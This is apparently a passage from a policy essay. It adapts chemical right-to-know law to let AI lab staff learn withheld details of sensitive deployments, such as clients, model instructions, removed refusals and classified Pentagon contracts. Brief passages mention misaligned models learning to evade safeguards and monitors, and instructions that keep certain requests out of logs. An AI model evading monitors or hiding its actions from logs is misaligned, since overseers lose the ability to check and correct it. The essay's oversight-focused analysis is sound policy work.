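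In the sample record, the lab withholds the name of the government that is planning for a strike. Suppose it also withholds the model's full instructions and gives only the one-line summary "Carry out any lawful request from the six users". On 3 March, the engineer who removed the model's refusals reads the record. A manager had said this version was for safety testing, so the engineer asks for the client's name and the full instructions.

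### What the record must show anyway

Like a chemical data sheet, the record must show that information has been withheld. A manufacturer may withhold an ingredient's name for only one reason, trade secrecy. A lab might have four: commercial secrecy, a promise to a client, the danger of the information itself, and classification. The lab should have to give its reason for each omission, because the remedies differ. For instance, a confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect a commercial secret, but it can't authorize the disclosure of classified information.

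The rule should also bar the lab from withholding certain entries, just as a manufacturer can't withhold a chemical's hazards. These would include the type of client, the purpose, whose instructions the model follows and which refusals the lab has removed. Otherwise, a lab could open a record and then black out everything in it.

Instead of naming a client, the lab could give a category from a standard list, much as chemical data sheets can give a fixed concentration range instead of an exact figure. "A national government" is too broad a category, since it covers both an elected government facing a dock strike and a junta facing an uprising. The list could separate civilian ministries, police, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and show whether the country holds competitive elections. The lab would have to use the narrowest category that fits.

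Categories are harder to apply here than they are for chemicals. A concentration of 8% clearly falls between 5% and 10%, but people disagree about which elections are competitive. A narrow category can also reveal the client, for example if only one elected government is facing a general strike that month. OSHA accepts a similar risk when it requires manufacturers to print exposure limits.

### Which reasons should count?

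The painter has to give at least one of seven health reasons, and none of them fits the engineer. A list for AI labs might accept a request for information that an employee needs in order to:

1. check whether the record is accurate;
2. work out whether the use breaks a law or the lab's published policies;
3. test or improve the safeguards;
4. decide whether to do work that contributes to the use;
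5. report a specific concern to someone with the authority to act on it.

The first reason applies to the engineer because the record contradicts what the manager said. It also applies to the people who allocate computing power, or anyone else whose own knowledge doesn't match an entry, but not to an employee who is merely curious about what the executives are doing.

The fourth reason is the hardest to limit because almost everyone who improves a general-purpose model contributes to all its uses, so thousands of people could give it. But as in chemical law, the employee would also have to explain why other information would not be enough. For example, most people could decide whether to help plan police operations against strikers without knowing which country the strikers lived in.

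By the same test, the lab could probably refuse to give the engineer the client's name, at least at first. It could instead say that the client won a contested election last year and is not under sanctions. If the engineer had a specific reason to think the deal broke sanctions law, the reviewer could check the name without passing it on.

The instructions are different because the engineer can't check a summary of them without seeing the full text. A summary such as "Carry out any lawful request from the six users" would still be accurate if the full instructions also told the model to leave certain requests out of its logs.

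### The agreement and the answer

The engineer would then sign a confidentiality agreement. Lab staff have already promised to keep their employer's secrets, so this agreement would mainly set out whom the engineer may tell. The painter can use an ingredient's name to choose safer gloves, but the engineer would have to tell someone else to protect a striker in another country. An agreement copied from chemical law would therefore leave the engineer unable to use the information.

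It should therefore let the engineer talk to the outside reviewer, the lab's board, a lawyer, any authority that can lawfully receive a report, and colleagues who have signed the same agreement. Unlike the painter, who must tell the manufacturer about any disclosure to OSHA, the engineer should not have to tell the lab about a disclosure to an authority, because that would warn the people the engineer might be reporting.

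The rule would still forbid the engineer from telling the strikers or a newspaper. Some employees would find that intolerable, but a rule that let recipients publish client names would do little to protect any secret.

A chemical manufacturer has 30 days to refuse a request in writing. With the same deadline, a lab could wait until 2 April, when the strike might be over. Five working days, the time New Jersey gives employers to hand over their surveys, would be more suitable. The refusal should still contain the evidence and reasons that a chemical manufacturer has to give, but someone other than the six users should write it.

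If the lab didn't reply, the engineer could go straight to the reviewer, as the painter can. The engineer should also be able to stop working on that version of the model without losing pay, as New Jersey allows when an employer ignores a written request.

### Who would do OSHA's job?

OSHA rules on such requests for chemicals, but no agency now does so for AI labs. Charnock and colleagues name METR, California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office as possible recipients of confidential reports, but settling disputes between a lab and its staff requires different powers from those needed to receive reports.

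| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Has handled trade secret disputes since the 1980s | Its authority covers danger to workers, not to other people |
| California's attorney general | Can already sue large developers and receive reports from their staff | Would need technical advice |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Already receives confidential summaries about internal use | Leaves enforcement to the attorney general |
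| EU AI Office | Already receives confidential reports and can enforce the AI Act | Covers only companies that offer models in the EU |
| METR or a similar evaluator | Has examined internal models at four leading companies | Has no legal powers and depends on the companies' cooperation |

For labs based in California, the best arrangement seems to be for the attorney general to decide cases with advice from an independent evaluator. The evaluator could read the instructions on the lab's premises, so there would be no extra copy to guard, and say whether the summary was fair. The attorney general could then order disclosure. The legislature would have to give the attorney general this power, and someone else would have to decide cases in which the client was a California agency.

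The reviewer also needs a deadline, which chemical law doesn't set for OSHA. Thirty days would be reasonable, with a faster procedure when the use is about to begin.

### Are a model's instructions an ingredient or a process?

A painter with a good enough reason can learn a secret ingredient, but the standard does not require a company to disclose secret process information "under any circumstances", according to the text on ILPI's site. If a model's instructions count as process information, the lab could refuse the engineer's request without answering the stated need, and the reviewer could not order it to disclose them.

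There is a case for treating a model's instructions as a process. A lab may spend months wording a behaviour specification and then use it to train the model, much as a manufacturer adjusts the temperature of a reaction, and a rival could copy the text. But the instructions also shape what the model does each time someone uses it, as an additive affects every coat of paint. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish general specifications for their public models, so their rivals presumably gain little from reading them.

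The best approach is to treat a lab's instructions to a model, including whom to obey, what to refuse and what to keep quiet about, like a chemical product's ingredients and disclose them. How the lab got the model to comply, including its training data and methods, should be treated like a manufacturing process and stay secret.

The rule should treat an instruction the same way wherever the lab puts it. If only system prompts counted as ingredients, a lab could train the same instruction into the model and call it process information. Chemical law counts impurities that a process leaves behind as part of the substance, and a loyalty that training leaves behind should likewise count as part of the model.

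A dispute over a Pentagon contract shows why staff might want to read the contract's text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon released papers describing special OpenAI models that would "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the reporters hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not final. The Pentagon promised the correct document but gave no definite date. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it quotes the company's denial in full.

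In the later contract for classified networks, the section with the same heading is entirely redacted. OpenAI had said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off". Both statements may well be true, but OpenAI's engineers have to take them on trust unless they can see the relevant clause. If a lab could never keep secret which refusals it had removed, staff would not need to request that information.

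### Leaks among thousands of staff

Labs have good reason to worry about leaks. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

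Ding stole technology for AI supercomputing, which a right to know about uses would not require a lab to disclose. The case shows that a trusted engineer can steal, but it is weak evidence of whether staff would leak a client's name.

A more relevant case came in October, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's statement did not describe the information, so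 it is hard to judge how harmful the sharing was. But the case suggests that any right to consult an outside evaluator should be written into law, so that employees can't be fired for using it.

A secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for five people and 95% for 3,000. The real probabilities are unknown, but with any plausible figure, a lab should expect that whatever it tells all its staff will eventually reach the press.

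A lab should therefore include in the open part of each record only what it could tolerate seeing in a newspaper. This would tempt the lab to be vague, which is another reason for standard wording. Keeping information from staff doesn't reliably prevent leaks either, as Google found with its Pentagon talks.

### Asking through a representative

Giving the withheld details to a few representatives, rather than to everyone who asks, would limit the number of people who could leak them. Staff could elect, say, five people to read the details on behalf of anyone who asked. A recognised union could also do this, as it can under chemical law, but no leading lab has one yet.

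Representatives could also compare requests and notice, for example, that three engineers on different teams had doubts about the same project, while keeping those engineers' names from management. They could report a conclusion without the details. For instance, after reading the instructions, they could tell staff whether the instructions match the record. Confirming a match would reassure the engineer without revealing the text, and reporting a mismatch would alert the whole staff.

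But the rule would then depend on those five people, who might grow close to the executives or miss something a specialist would see. The engineer who removed the refusals, for example, may be the only person who could tell that the instructions were written for a different version of the model.

In *Auchter*, the Third Circuit objected to go-betweens mainly because many workers had no health professional to ask. Elected representatives would meet that objection if every employee could reach them.

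The best arrangement is probably to give all staff the record, give representatives the withheld details on request, and show an individual those details when checking them requires that person's knowledge. Under that rule, the engineer would see the instructions and the representatives would see the client's name.

### Clients who want secrecy

A client's name is partly the client's secret. A company testing AI to monitor its warehouse staff may not want its competitors or workers to know, and the lab may have promised not to tell anyone.

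If a promise to keep a client's name secret overrode the rule, any lab could escape the rule by putting a confidentiality clause in its contracts. A statute should therefore apply to new contracts whatever they say, and let the lab share the client's name with employees who have a recognised need and sign a confidentiality agreement. Clients would know this before they signed, which would help defend the rule against a claim that the government had taken their property. For older contracts, the lab could disclose only the client's category until the contract is renewed.

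Some clients would switch to a less open supplier, particularly if the rule covered only one state. The loss should be limited, because most commercial work would not require a separate record. But the clients most likely to leave would be those with the most sensitive uses, and staff at their new supplier might know even less.

When both sides have secrets, each can also use the other's as a reason to disclose nothing. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government redacted descriptions of some of the work it was buying, citing both corporate confidentiality and military secrecy. A lab could then tell staff that the redactions were the customer's decision. The reviewer should ask whose secret each item is and require that party to support the claim.

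A lab may also have no usage records to hand over. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning that the company keeps no record of what the customer typed or what the model answered. Under such a contract, the engineer could learn the client's name and the instructions but not how the client had used the model.

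### Information that is dangerous in itself

Disclosing the name of a chemical ingredient rarely helps anyone do harm, but disclosing some facts about a model could. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. They think that labs can usually describe their alignment practices safely, but that details of safeguards might show an attacker how to get past them.

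In the sample record, the lab can safely disclose that an automated monitor checks the sessions. It should keep the exact phrases that trigger the monitor out of the open register, partly because the six users could avoid those phrases if they knew them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that misaligned models could learn how to evade safeguards. The register raises the same concern, since a lab's models work on the same computers as its staff and might read whatever the staff can read.

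A confidentiality agreement is weak protection for this kind of information. A court can order an engineer to pay for a lost contract, but money would not undo an attack that used a leaked method for defeating the safeguards against weapons design. Under chemical right-to-know rules, OSHA can add restrictions when a signed agreement would not protect a secret well enough. Restrictions at a lab might include reading the material only in a supervised room, without a phone or a way to copy it.

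For the most dangerous details, even a supervised room may be too risky. The evaluator could instead test the monitor and tell the engineer whether it worked, which is what the engineer needs to know. A lab could claim danger as a pretext, so the evaluator should confirm that the details are dangerous before the lab can withhold them from everyone else.

### Classified work

If the client were the Pentagon and the project were classified, no reason or agreement with the lab would get the engineer the information. The engineer would need a security clearance, and the government would have to accept that the job required those particular facts.

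The same restriction can keep a lab's engineers from reporting problems to its leaders. An engineer with a security clearance who works with the military might see a model being misused but be unable to tell a chief executive who lacks one.

On 25 March 2026, Senator Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft AI about this problem (Senator Warner's office, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). They asked whether each company had procedures to "enable cleared staff to alert uncleared corporate leadership of potential misuse", and requested documents to prove it. They also asked whether any contract limited what the company could tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use.

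The senators asked for replies by 3 April. No company appears to have published one, though some may have answered privately. Google signed its own classified agreement about three weeks after the deadline.

In February, OpenAI said that it would run its own safety systems on the models, and that cleared engineers would help the government with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This suggests that some OpenAI staff can see at least part of what happens, but the company did not explain how they would report a problem to anyone without a clearance. Its contract of 27 February may explain this. The contract lets OpenAI engineers work in combat commands and has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted that whole section. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it obtained, though it was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

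An engineer without a clearance is unlikely to get more of this information than members of Congress, who have also struggled to get it. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the contracts except that they allowed all lawful operational uses on classified systems. In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees were still requesting a closed-door briefing on contracts and record keeping, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

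A right to know could still cover the unclassified outline of such a deal: that the contract exists, which models it applies to, its unclassified terms, and how many employees have clearances to work on it. The lab should tell staff this before signing, when they can still object. Google could have told its engineers at least some of this in April.

One of the elected representatives could also hold a clearance. If the contract allowed it, that person could issue a short unclassified statement every quarter saying whether cleared staff had raised any unresolved concerns. Both sides would have to agree on the wording in advance, because even an unexplained "yes" might reveal something. Forethought proposes changing the whistleblower laws so that people in national security work can take the concerns themselves to Congress.

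The government might refuse to sign a contract on these terms. In August, a federal judge overturned Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, but few companies would want to repeat its experience. If only one lab asked for a staff disclosure clause, it could lose the work to a rival. Congress could prevent this by requiring the same clause in every such contract.
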